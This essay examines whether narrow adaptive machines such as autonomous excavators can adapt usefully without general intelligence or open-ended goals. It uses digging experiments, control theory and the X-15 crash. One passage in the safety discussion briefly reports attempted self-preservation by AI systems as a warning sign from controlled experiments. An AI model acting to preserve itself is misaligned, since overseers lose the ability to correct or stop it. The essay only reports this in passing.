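# Whether narrow adaptive robots can be useful and avoid developing open-ended goals

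## The question and the background it needs

Some robots do heavy, repetitive work such as digging soil, hauling rock, lifting parcels and stacking pallets. The work is narrow, since each machine has one task or a small family of tasks. But nobody can list in advance every soil, load, slope and worn bearing that such a machine will meet, so its designers have to give it some way of adjusting to what it finds. Some people think a machine can adjust very well and still be only a good digger, while others think a machine that copes with whatever it meets must already be well on the way to having purposes of its own.

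An excavator has to dig a trench two metres deep through ground of unknown hardness. The simplest way to automate this is to record a good operator lowering the bucket, pulling it in, curling, lifting, swinging and dumping, then replay the motion with the same distances and timings. This works in the soil where the operator made the recording. In stiff clay, the same pull may stall the hydraulics or lever the machine's tracks off the ground. In loose sand, the bucket may fill halfway through, so the rest of the pull is wasted. Even in uniform soil, the second scoop starts from a surface that the first has reshaped.

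Surveying the site beforehand would be of limited help, because soil properties are hard to predict and can vary within a single scoop (Egli, 2024, *Learning-Based Excavator Automation*, doctoral thesis, ETH Zurich). One cautious motion will not work for every soil either, because the best digging plan differs significantly between soils (Osa, Osajima and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Adaptive Policies for Autonomous Excavation Under Various Soil Conditions*).

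A fixed motion often still works, but less well than one that adapts. In *Soil-Adaptive Autonomous Excavation*, Yajima, Katsuma and colleagues estimated the density of the soil and then searched for an efficient digging path. In field trials in soft soil, their method was 27.7% more efficient than one with fixed parameters. In *From Target Selection to Digging*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap on a scaled-down hydraulic excavator. Over twenty scoops, a routine that drove the cylinders to preset positions averaged 2.68 kg a scoop, while a controller trained on recordings of skilled operators averaged 6.52 kg. The fixed routine did use measurements of the cylinders to detect when each stage had finished. The machine dug from a pile of one soil type, so the comparison did not test hard ground.

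### Three separate claims

So the excavator must adjust. What else has to be true of a machine that adjusts well enough to be useful? People often run three claims together here:

1. Useful adaptation requires general intelligence, that is, competence across many unrelated tasks, including tasks outside the machine's training.
2. Useful adaptation requires a self-model: information inside the machine about its own body, its abilities or its continued existence.
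3. Useful adaptation brings open-ended goals, meaning goals with no limit on their extent, their duration or the effort they take, or goals that the machine sets for itself.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, they may hold that an excavator needs information about its arm's reach and strength to dig in unknown ground, but deny that it needs any skill outside digging or that the work gives it a purpose beyond the trench. The claims also call for different evidence. Those about general intelligence and a self-model are claims of necessity, so a single useful machine that lacked either one would refute the corresponding claim. The claim about goals is less precise. If it means that adaptation always brings open-ended goals, one counterexample would refute it too. If it means only that adaptation makes such goals more likely as machines improve, a single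 excavator can neither confirm nor refute it.

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, Kriuk (2026) puts adaptive systems in a category between narrow and general ones, and says that only general systems form goals. This separates adaptation from goals and ties goals to generality by definition, which can hide the difficulty of the question. Kriuk also uses "adaptive" in a special sense. The more a system can perform well on diverse tasks without hyperparameters, the settings that a designer picks by hand, the more adaptive it is. An excavator with dozens of hand-picked settings could therefore fall short of Kriuk's definition even if it adapts well to clay.

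The question matters mainly because of safety. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the condition in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation among the warning signs from controlled experiments. Those experiments concern AI systems in general, and none used digging machines. Some people also care about the machine's moral standing, since a machine with a sense of itself and its own aims might have claims on us that a pump does not.

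### Sensors, actuators and feedback

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a signal. On the excavator that Zhao and colleagues built, encoders measure how far each hydraulic cylinder has extended. Roboticists call such readings of a machine's own joints and cylinders proprioception. The excavator also has a laser scanner (LiDAR) that maps the height of the soil, and a forward-facing camera. An actuator turns a signal into force or movement. Hydraulic cylinders move the excavator's arm, which consists of the boom, stick and bucket, and an electric drive rotates the upper body.

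Feedback means that the machine measures the result of its movement and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. Write *d\** for the depth wanted and *d* for the depth measured. The plainest feedback rule is

speed of lowering = *k* × (*d\** − *d*)

where *k*, the gain, is a number that the engineer chooses. Suppose the trench is to be 2 metres deep and *k* is 0.5 per second. With the bucket at 1.4 metres the rule commands 0.3 metres a second; at 1.9 metres it commands 0.05. The rule corrects the error whatever the cause, be it a hard layer or a leaking seal, and it contains no information about which of them it was.

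*Robot Learning* (2025), a tutorial built around software from the company Hugging Face, adds the same kind of term, error times gain, to the planned velocity of a robot arm. It also notes that engineers have to tune the gains laboriously for each system, and that a tool that keeps making and breaking contact with things undermines the mathematics that would otherwise guarantee stability. A digging bucket does this almost constantly. Hydraulics also have a dead zone, a range of small commands that produce hardly any movement.

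A policy is the rule, programmed or learned, by which a robot turns what it senses into what it does. The depth rule above is a very small policy. Learned policies are now usually neural networks, which are long calculations done in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple curve to the next layer. The multipliers are called weights, and training changes them. Zhao and colleagues use one such network to bring the empty bucket to the pile and carry the load to the truck. It takes in 38 numbers, including cylinder positions, the distance to the next waypoint and the angle of the bucket, and outputs one command each for the boom, stick, bucket and swing. It has two layers of 256 units, which give it roughly 77,000 weights.

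### How engineers train a policy

In reinforcement learning the policy acts, a formula scores each step with a number called the reward, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The quantity to maximise is the expected total over an episode. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on the Hugging Face library, writes it as

*J*(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ ]

where π is the policy, *r*ₜ the reward at step *t*, and E the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

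In this example, engineers wrote a reward that gives the policy credit for each waypoint the bucket reaches and a larger bonus for finishing the path. The policy loses credit for straying from the path, holding the bucket at the wrong angle, and issuing commands that are jerky or fall in the dead zone. This reward is used during training. On site, the machine usually runs the trained weights without computing any reward.

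In imitation learning, engineers record a person doing the job and train a network to produce the actions that the person took in the same situations. According to *LeRobot*, this removes the need to design a reward and reduces risky trial and error. Zhao and colleagues used this method for the digging stroke, which requires coordinated penetrating, curling and lifting. They recorded 104 scoops under remote control and trained a policy that predicts the next twenty joystick commands from a camera image and proprioceptive readings. The machine carries out ten of these commands, then takes a new image and predicts again. The engineers froze the weights before the policy went to work, but it could still respond to a changed pile, because a different image gives a different output from the same weights.

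Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts, and the bad ones are expensive on a real excavator, so engineers commonly train in simulation first. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) adds that feedback from real robots can be incomplete or late, which makes learning on them harder still. Egli simulated the forces between bucket and soil with a standard formula, the fundamental equation of earthmoving, and varied the soil parameters heavily between runs. To score well across all those soils, a policy has to respond to signs of hard or soft ground in the machine's own movements. Egli found that the trained controller did this on the real machine without being given the soil parameters. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation* (2024), which Egli wrote with two colleagues, describes the tests on a 12-ton excavator, in which the controller also kept to a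 maximum depth set by the trench design.

Simulations never match the world exactly, and roboticists call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real problem. The loss can be small. When Zhao and colleagues ran a policy with the same weights on ten matched movements in simulation and on the real machine, it completed all ten in both settings, averaging 2.69 seconds in simulation and 3.06 on the machine. The test was lenient, though, because a movement counted as complete once the bucket tip came within 25 centimetres of its target.

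### Action models and planners

The policies described so far are small, and each serves one machine. An action model is a much larger network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. It is usually called a vision-language-action model in the literature. According to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the term came in with a system named RT-2. Engineers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots so that it outputs movements as well as, or instead of, words. RT-2 wrote its movements as text. Engineers hope that what the network learned about objects from the web will help it handle them. Most recent action models have between three and seven billion weights. This size makes them slow, and a model may compute its output only a few times a second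 while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. The usual remedy is to predict a short sequence of future movements at once, as Zhao and colleagues' digging policy does.

A planner is the part of a robot system that breaks an instruction into steps and assigns them. In the two-part designs that *VLAMotor* (2026) describes, the planner is a large vision-language network that translates a complex task into a sequence of basic actions, and a separate policy converts each action into motor commands. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with "flat" systems, in which a single model turns the instruction directly into movement. For the trench, a planner might break the instruction "dig from this stake to that one, two metres deep" into steps such as "move to the first stake", "dig" and "empty the bucket". A digging policy would fill the bucket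 without ever receiving the whole instruction.

Sequencing can be done without a large network. Zhao and colleagues use a scheduler that cycles through approaching, digging, carrying and dumping in a fixed order, and hands control to different software at each stage. Dumping is a fixed routine that involves no learning. One excavator can therefore combine a scripted motion, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and another trained by imitation, with ordinary feedback control beneath them all. Describing what "the robot" has learned can be misleading unless the description specifies which part.

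### The machines in view in 2026

Four kinds of machine matter most here. Haul trucks carry rock and soil along set routes, but their loads and the road surfaces change. Waldschmidt (2026), in *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES*, reports that autonomy has been common in mining for decades and is now reaching quarries and building sites. Excavators have a harder job because the ground resists them and changes with every stroke. Bedrock Robotics (2026), which fits existing excavators with sensors and computers, says its machines now work without an operator once a site manager has set the initial plan. Its competitor Gravis Robotics claims its technology adjusts to changing ground in real time, according to Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026). Both claims come from the companies themselves. Warehouse arms mostly stay in one place,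 but the next parcel may be heavier, softer or more awkwardly placed than the last. Humanoids, which have two arms and usually two legs, are the least specialised of the four, and their makers hope to use one body for many jobs. Action models can already transfer skills between different robot bodies. Kadam and Parsa cite Gemini Robotics 1.5, a Google model that does this between two-armed robots and a humanoid called Apollo.

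## Scripted control and adaptive control

Gravis Robotics claims that its technology adjusts to changing ground, but this could describe several quite different excavators. One might pull more gently when the hydraulics strain, another might keep a running estimate of how hard the soil is, and a third might keep training its network between scoops. All three count as adaptive under the usual contrast between "scripted" and "adaptive" machines. It is more useful to classify them by what changes inside the controller while the machine is working.

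### What changes during operation

| What changes | What stays fixed | On the excavator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole motion | The machine replays a recorded stroke |
| The command | The rule that computes the command | The bucket slows down as it nears two metres |
| The controller's parameters | The procedure that adjusts them | The gain drops when the arm starts to shake |
| A memory inside a network | The network's weights | Half a second of pushing into clay alters the rest of the stroke |
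| The weights | The training procedure and its score | The network trains on each scoop before making the next |
| The objective | Perhaps nothing | The machine swaps the two-metre trench for some other aim |

Few machines are as rigid as the top row describes. The fixed digging routine of Zhao and colleagues checked its cylinders, so it could adjust its timing to the soil while keeping the same positions. Most taught motions rely on similar low-level feedback.

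Ordinary feedback control continually changes the command. The depth rule gives a new speed at every measurement, but its gain and target depth stay as the engineer set them.

In gain scheduling, the controller looks up its gain in a table that engineers worked out beforehand for different conditions. An excavator might use one gain with its arm tucked in and a lower one at full reach. According to *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*, gain scheduling is enough when the process changes in a known and predictable way, as when a paper machine changes speed. An adaptive controller also uses information it gathers while operating. Åström and Wittenmark's textbook *Adaptive Control* defines it as "a controller with adjustable parameters and a mechanism for adjusting the parameters". Taken literally, this definition also covers gain scheduling. The narrower sense, which requires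 information gathered during operation, is more useful for unknown ground because engineers can't fill in a table for soil that hasn't been measured.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces adaptive control to the design of aircraft autopilots and describes an early mechanism that adjusted a control parameter by a simple rule. Adaptive controllers still work on that principle.

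A neural network with frozen weights can also change internally, if it has a memory. At each step it takes in a reading *o* and a list of stored numbers *h*, then puts out an action and a new list:

*a* = *g*(*h*, *o*),  *h*′ = *f*(*h*, *o*)

Training fixes the functions *f* and *g*, but the stored numbers depend on what has happened since the machine started, so the same reading can lead to different actions at different times.

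Controllers whose weights change on the job are rarer in digging. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo, 2025) describes one in its review of earlier work. Engineers first trained a network alongside a conventional controller, then let it update during repeated digging. It needed several digging cycles to adjust and relied on the soil staying the same from one cycle to the next, which is a serious drawback for a machine meant to cope with changing soil.

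The bottom row is easy to misread, because a machine can change its target without changing its objective. Zhao and colleagues say their system updates the digging goal after every scoop. The system divides the pile into ten-centimetre cells and scores each eligible cell by a formula. Soil thickness has a weight of 0.35, confidence in the measurement 0.25, distance from the edge 0.20, and height and roughness 0.10 each. The best cell changes with the pile, while the formula and its weights stay fixed. The "goal" is an intermediate result, like the speed that the depth rule computes. A machine would change its objective if it began to score cells for something else, or stopped digging to do another activity. None of the excavators described so far does this.

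The selector also has a small memory that limits how often it switches cells. It switches only when a new cell beats the current one by a margin and stays ahead for three frames. On recorded scans of stationary piles, the chosen spot jumped once in 1,041 comparisons between successive frames. With a simpler rule that always chose the highest point, it jumped 300 times in 1,056. The benefit to digging was modest. In six paired trials, the selector averaged about a third of a kilogram more per scoop, and more than half of that gain came from a single pair.

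The table does not rank systems by intelligence or danger. For example, an action model with billions of frozen weights can do far more than a two-parameter controller that constantly retunes itself.

### A worked example

Suppose that one pass of the bucket with effort *u* removes a depth *y* of soil, and that

*y* = *b* × *u*

where *b* is large in soft ground and small in hard ground. The target is 1 decimetre a pass, so that twenty passes make a two-metre trench. The engineer assumed that *b* is 1, but the ground is twice as hard as that and the true *b* is 0.5.

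The script applies an effort of 1 and removes 0.5 decimetres on every pass. If it stops after twenty passes, the trench is one metre deep.

The adaptive controller keeps an estimate of *b*, written *b̂*, and applies the effort 1/*b̂*, which would be exactly right if the estimate were. After each pass it divides the depth removed by the effort applied, and moves its estimate halfway towards the result:

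*b̂*(next) = *b̂* + ½ × (*y*/*u* − *b̂*)

| Pass | Estimate of *b* | Effort | Depth removed (script) | Depth removed (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 1.78 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

The effort column is for the adaptive controller. The controller corrects only half its error on each pass because real measurements are noisy, and a full correction would let one bad reading throw the estimate off completely. With perfect measurements, it could correct the whole error at once and hit the target on the second pass.

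The estimate changed after every pass, while the target stayed at 1. The update formula changes only *b̂*, so the target depth cannot increase, however many passes the machine makes. An engineer could write a program that also changed the target, but it would need a second update rule.

A feedback controller that keeps no estimate also does well here. After each pass it adds the shortfall to its effort, so the next *u* is *u* + (1 − *y*). It removes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94 decimetres, slightly better than the adaptive controller. An estimate helps when the target changes. Suppose both controllers have settled and the site manager now wants 2 decimetres a pass. The adaptive controller divides 2 by its estimate of 0.5, applies an effort of 4 and removes the right amount on the first pass. The feedback controller removes 1.5 decimetres on the first pass and 1.75 on the second, approaching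 2 gradually. This comparison doesn't settle whether one number like *b̂* amounts to a model of the ground.

Learning on the job can make the controller perform worse. It can estimate *b* only by digging, and a very gentle pass provides little information because noise swamps the measurement. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* describes this as a tension between identifying a process and controlling it. A machine may control badly if it concentrates on identification, or learn too little if it concentrates on control. An excavator's test scoop, for example, might fill the bucket less well than an ordinary one.

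### Digging with frozen weights

Recent experiments suggest that an excavator can cope with a wide range of soils without this on-site estimation. Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, trained a policy to pick up large rocks with an ordinary digging bucket. This is difficult because the bucket may not get deep enough in hard soil, so that the rock slides along in front of it, and may fill with earth in soft soil, leaving no room for the rock.

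The policy receives joint positions, speeds and torques, the pose of the bucket, its own previous command, and only twenty laser points on the surface of the rock. It outputs speeds for five joints. It was trained entirely in simulation, on about eight years of simulated experience. The first stage put the rock right in front of the bucket in soft soil, and later stages varied the soil and moved the rock further away. The reward gave a bonus of 20 for lifting a rock clear of the ground in a curled bucket, and much smaller amounts for intermediate steps, such as getting the bucket under the rock. It did not specify how to dig in each kind of soil. An attempt ended in failure if the machine's base moved too fast, so a policy that dug too deeply into hard ground would presumably have scored badly.

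On a real 12-ton excavator, the policy dragged the bucket along the surface in hard soil and moved it more directly down in soft soil. The bucket's horizontal path was about 40% longer in hard soil. The dragging appeared when torque was high during the first attempts to penetrate. The system never estimated cohesion, friction or any other property of the soil. The 40% figure comes from representative trajectories, so the average difference may not be the same.

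The policy succeeded in 28 of 40 field trials, or 70%. A human operator with about 300 hours of experience succeeded in 33, a difference that could easily be chance. The policy did better in soft soil, where it succeeded in 90% of trials with small rocks and 80% with large ones, than in hard soil, where it succeeded in 50% and 60%. The largest gap between the operator and the policy was with small rocks in hard soil, where the operator succeeded in 80% of trials.

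Most of the failures involved seeing the rock. A small rock disappears behind the bucket in the final approach, and the vision system loses track of it, whereas the operator remembered where it was. The policy could handle unknown soil using little more than current readings, because resistance shows up in the torques at once. But a hidden rock produces no such signal, so a memory of its position would have helped.

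In the table's terms, most of this policy's response to soil is feedback, because its weights were frozen and, apart from its last command, it stored only a short history of the swing joint, to allow for delays in the hydraulics. The rule that turns torques into commands is far more complicated than the depth rule, but by the strict definition the policy is hardly an adaptive controller. The adjusting happened beforehand, when training in the simulator shaped one rule that works across many soils. The limits of that rule reflect what the engineers rewarded. Grütter and colleagues gave the same simulated task to an earlier policy, which was trained with the same soil model but rewarded for scooping up soil. It averaged 33%, compared with 94% for the new policy, and almost always failed in hard soil.

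Molaei and colleagues used an even simpler policy to control a simulated 66-ton excavator. It has no memory, and its only input is the latest observation, which consists of 17 numbers that give the state of the arm, the tilt of the cabin, and the positions of the bucket, the rock and the rock's destination. Training took about 17 hours on one workstation. The rocks varied during training, but the soil was always the same cohesive dirt. In ten test episodes under those conditions, the policy succeeded nine times. It succeeded eight times with new rock shapes and seven times in sand, which was not used in training.

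In one successful sand run, the rock reached its goal and then drifted out. The bucket briefly reversed and brought it back, a movement that did not appear in the runs examined in dirt. Ten episodes per condition are too few to support Molaei and colleagues' conclusion that the policy is not sensitive to changes in the material, because nine, eight and seven successes are about as consistent with a real decline as with none. The simulation also supplied the rock's exact position and carried out commands without delay. Two people who tried the same task succeeded 12 times in 20, but they used a keyboard and a flat screen, so their results are little evidence of how the policy compares with skilled operators.

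The framework by Zhao and colleagues provides some evidence from continuous work on a small, real excavator. In three runs of five scoops each, the excavator chose where to dig, dug, carried and dumped without human intervention, and averaged 6.32 kg a scoop. The professional demonstrations used for training averaged 6.95 kg. The load held up through the fifth scoop even though the pile changed shape every time. The excavator adjusted to each new shape by using new sensor readings. The model's weights stayed frozen, so the machine was no better at digging after the fifteenth scoop than before the first.

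Responding to feedback has limits. *In-Situ Soil-Property Estimation and Bayesian Mapping with a Simulated Compact Track Loader* (Wagner, Soylemezoglu and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) gives the example of a bulldozer filling a ditch that has hard clay nearby and soft loam further away. A machine that responds only to resistance will avoid stalling in the clay but collect little soil on each pass, whereas one with a record of where the ground is soft can cut the loam and carry it over the clay. Wagner and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate five soil properties, and the uncertainty of each estimate, from the recent movements of a simulated loader. The system combines the estimates on a map, giving more weight to the more certain ones. In early simulated tests, the map showed which regions needed more force. The method has not yet been shown to fill ditches faster, but the example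 makes a reasonable case that feedback is enough to control the stroke and that choosing where to dig requires more than feedback.

### Networks that remember

Researchers dealt with the problem of hidden conditions earlier in walking robots. A single sensor reading from a leg isn't enough to determine whether the ground is slippery or the robot is carrying a load. In *Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues addressed this by training in two stages. In the first, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using 17 numbers that described conditions a real robot could not measure directly, such as friction, added weight and motor strength. A small network compressed the 17 numbers into eight. In the second stage, another network learned to estimate those eight from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands.

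On the real robot, this second network updated its eight numbers about ten times a second, and the walking policy used them a hundred times a second. With all the weights frozen, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass, though it managed to descend a set of steps on a hiking trail in only 70% of attempts. Like *b̂* in the worked example, the eight numbers change with conditions, and the policy uses them to choose its next movement. Training determined what they represent, whereas an engineer chose the meaning of *b̂*.

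OpenAI had already relied on memory in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The network controlled the fingers, while an ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The network was trained in simulation, and whenever it did well, the software widened the range of cube sizes, frictions and other physical properties it had to handle. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles in about 20% of attempts and easier ones in 60%. In a more relevant experiment, done in simulation, OpenAI wiped the network's memory partway through a run. The next few turns took longer, then the times came down again. The weights were fixed throughout, so the improvement must have come from what the network had stored in memory.

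Both projects are old by the standards of robotics, but their basic approach is still used. Qi, Kumar and colleagues used the two-stage method in 2022 for a hand that rotates objects with its fingertips. The boulder policy takes the same basic approach. It was trained in simulation under varied conditions and runs on the machine with frozen weights, but it has almost no memory.

### Three cases near the border

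A simple thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 19.5 degrees and off when it rises above 20.5. Its command changes all day, but it records nothing about the house, so it is a feedback controller but not an adaptive one. Some thermostats also time how long the house takes to warm up, then start the heating earlier or later the next morning. These are adaptive in a small way, because they adjust a parameter to a condition their designers did not specify. They have no open-ended goals, so adaptation does not always bring such goals with it.

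A frozen network with a memory is harder to classify, but it makes more sense to count it as adaptive, along with the worked example. Someone could argue that the network does not adapt, since training finished at the factory and the machine only runs the result. The same argument would exclude the worked example, because the formula that updates *b̂* never changes either. Whether an engineer calls *b̂* a parameter or a stored number makes no difference to the digging, so a definition that counted *b̂* and excluded the eight numbers in the walking robot would depend on labels.

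The distinction between memory and weights still matters for safety. An engineer can clear a memory at the end of a shift, and the machine then starts the next day exactly as it left the test site. Changes to the weights persist, and may affect behaviour in conditions unrelated to those that prompted them. However, a memory does not guarantee good behaviour, because a long enough run of unusual readings could put the memory in a state that no tester saw.

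Suppose fifty excavators send their recordings to a server every evening. The server trains on them overnight and sends every machine new weights in the morning. Each excavator's weights stay fixed during the shift, but over a month the fleet and the server together form a system that changes its weights in response to the ground. This may or may not count as what European machinery law calls "self-evolving behaviour". The fixed and adaptive descriptions are both correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. The fixed description is enough for a person standing next to the trench, who needs to know what the machine can do that afternoon, but a safety engineer needs the adaptive one to judge whether Monday's tests still apply on Friday.

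Overnight training does not by itself give the fleet a new objective, because engineers choose the score and decide which recordings to use. Behaviour may still drift in ways they did not intend. If the score counts only kilograms per hour, each update may favour slightly rougher digging, and wear on the buckets may rise for weeks before anyone connects it to the digging. To prevent this, engineers can test each new set of weights before installing it and keep the old set in case the new one is worse.

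### The X-15 crash of 1967

An adaptive controller can be dangerous even with only a few adjustable numbers and no aims beyond its job. The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. Of the three built, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. The X-15-3 flew well for years. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reports that pilots generally rated it as highly as the other two or higher, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

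The MH-96 compared the aircraft's actual rate of rotation with the desired rate, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the control surfaces by the result. A high gain makes an aircraft respond quickly, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. The feedback rule in the worked example shows why. If the rule adds *k* times the shortfall to the effort, each pass multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *k* × *b*. When *b* = 0.5, setting *k* to 1 halves the error on each pass, but setting it to 5 makes the multiplier −1.5, so the error changes sign and grows by half each time.

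The highest safe gain for an aircraft depends on its speed and the density of the air, both of which varied enormously for the X-15. The MH-96 continuously adjusted its gain to find this limit. It monitored its own output in the frequency range where instability would first appear, lowering the gain if the oscillation there exceeded a fixed threshold and raising it otherwise. By design, this kept the aircraft close to instability during its flights.

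On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs what happened. A minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on. Adams reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, but ground control kept telling him he looked good. Near the top of its climb, the aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin. It came out after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 adaptive controller began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams died.

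Accounts differ on how far the controller was to blame for this. Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation. They conclude that the adaptive gains could not compensate for so large a change. In their simulation a modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault, and they claim that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely. One simulated fault is far too little evidence for that claim. They also worked from a transcript of radio messages and could not reproduce the recovery from the spin.

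Barshi and colleagues give more weight to the electrical fault, a confusing cockpit display and ground control's silence about the warnings. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had called off the mission. But they also attribute the final break-up to loads from the oscillation that the MH-96 induced, and note that engineers already knew it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. This account seems the more convincing of the two because it explains both how the aircraft got into trouble before the controller played a part and how the controller then prevented it from recovering.

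The MH-96 was still applying the rule its designers gave it, with the same threshold as on the previous 64 flights. It had no preference about where the aircraft went, and it did not resist being switched off. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he changed to manual control, but the evidence suggests he forgot under an extreme workload. Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

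Later designs still have this problem. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reviews a NASA programme that put a neural network in the control loop and let it keep learning in flight. It lists unpredictable behaviour during faults and unexpected flight conditions among the difficulties. Earthmoving machines have a milder version of the problem. Wagner and colleagues point out that high gains can cause dangerous oscillations in a hydraulic arm. An excavator that tunes its own gains therefore needs a hard upper limit on them and a stop control that works whatever the tuning software is doing.

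## Narrow and general competence in heavy work

An excavator that can dig in clay, sand and loam still only digs. People overlook this, which gives the claim that useful adaptation requires general intelligence much of its appeal. When they see a machine handle ground that nobody described to it, a skill they admire in good operators, they assume it has an operator's other abilities too.

### Breadth of tasks and breadth of conditions

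Breadth of tasks is the number of different jobs a machine can do. Breadth of conditions, which engineers usually call robustness, is the range of circumstances in which it can do a given job. A digger that works in any soil is robust but does only one job. A laboratory robot might fold towels, stack cups and open drawers, yet fail at all of them when someone moves the table. People tend to confuse the two kinds of breadth, probably because an experienced labourer has both and does many jobs in all weathers.

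One way to tell a new condition from a new task is to check whether the old measure of success still applies. Harder clay is a new condition, because the depth of the trench still shows how well the machine is doing. Lifting a boulder is a new task, because the machine has to get the bucket under a single object and keep it there, which trench depth doesn't measure. Grütter and colleagues' experiments suggest that this difference is real, since the policy rewarded for scooping up soil did far worse at lifting rocks than the one trained on rocks.

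It is sometimes unclear whether a robot faces a new task or the same task with an extra constraint. If a robot digging a trench uncovers a gas pipe, success now includes leaving the pipe intact. A designer who expected pipes would have included that constraint in the score from the start. Many events that site staff call exceptions similarly look like an extra condition but require a different task.

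Google DeepMind measures several kinds of breadth separately in its action models. Its web page for *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a progress score, which gives credit for partly finished work, of 0.83 on familiar cases, 0.81 when the scene looks different, 0.76 when the instructions are unfamiliar and 0.70 when the task is new. The score is lowest, at 0.54, for "action generalization", which covers objects in unfamiliar positions or with unfamiliar shapes and physical properties. So the model did better with new tasks than with new physical circumstances, which are what make an excavator's work difficult. The categories use different test cases, so small gaps between them mean little, but 0.54 is well below the rest.

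### Three accounts of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy (the power to change their surroundings). The generality scale runs from G.0 to G.5. An agent at G.1 masters one task and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related ones. An agent at G.2 masters a set of related tasks, and one at G.3 works across domains that draw on different cognitive abilities. G.4 covers most human cognitive tasks, and G.5 covers all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at G.1, a Waymo driverless car at G.2 and the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3.

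On this scale, an excavator that only digs trenches is at G.1, even if it can dig in any soil. If it could also grade slopes, load trucks and lift rocks, it would reach G.2. The range of conditions it can handle doesn't affect the rating, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count Waymo's ability to handle unexpected situations as autonomy. That seems right, but the scale's higher levels are less useful for robots because they are defined by cognitive tasks. A humanoid might never get past G.2, however many jobs like lifting, sweeping, sorting and carrying it learned.

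Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of four systems also bear on whether generality and goals go together. They rate Waymo above ChatGPT-3.5 for goal complexity, because it balances safety, speed and comfort while planning a route, but below it for generality. None of the four systems reaches GC.5, the top level of goal complexity and the only one that involves an agent generating its own goals. Generality and goal complexity can therefore vary separately to some extent, although four ratings made by judgement are weak evidence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't treat the two as fully independent, since they also write that more general agents can set and pursue their own objectives across domains.

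A machine with a low generality rating can still do harm. An agent that acts directly on the physical world gets an efficacy rating of E.3 even if its impact is constrained, the same rating as the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it controls a web browser and other software tools.

Kriuk uses "artificial adaptive intelligence" for the category between narrow and general systems. Kriuk says that an adaptive system needs to adapt by itself only to tasks within its scope, whereas general intelligence on most definitions also requires wide scope. An adaptive system also lacks three capacities that Kriuk requires of a general system, and an operator has to supply them. These are abstraction (forming levels of description that no designer specified), grounding (relating its contents to a world model that it can test and revise), and agency (setting and revising its own goals).

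This would describe a good excavator quite well, since the site manager sets the trench and the machine works out the digging. But Kriuk's main definition also requires competitive performance "across a diverse distribution of tasks", which a machine that only digs trenches cannot offer. Kriuk doesn't reconcile the two passages. Because Kriuk ties goals to generality by definition, the useful contribution here is conceptual. A system that adapts without human help and takes every goal from outside can be described without contradiction.

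Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that generality is the wrong aim. They think human intelligence is itself specialised, because evolution tuned it to tasks that mattered for survival. Humans seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their blind spots. For example, the best human chess player is poor at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. People are still extremely useful, so a machine doesn't have to be general to be useful either.

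They quote an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. The reply seems fair, but it has little bearing on digging. Someone who says that an excavator needs general intelligence usually means something like an ordinary person's range of abilities, and whether an excavator needs that range doesn't depend on whether the range should be called "general."

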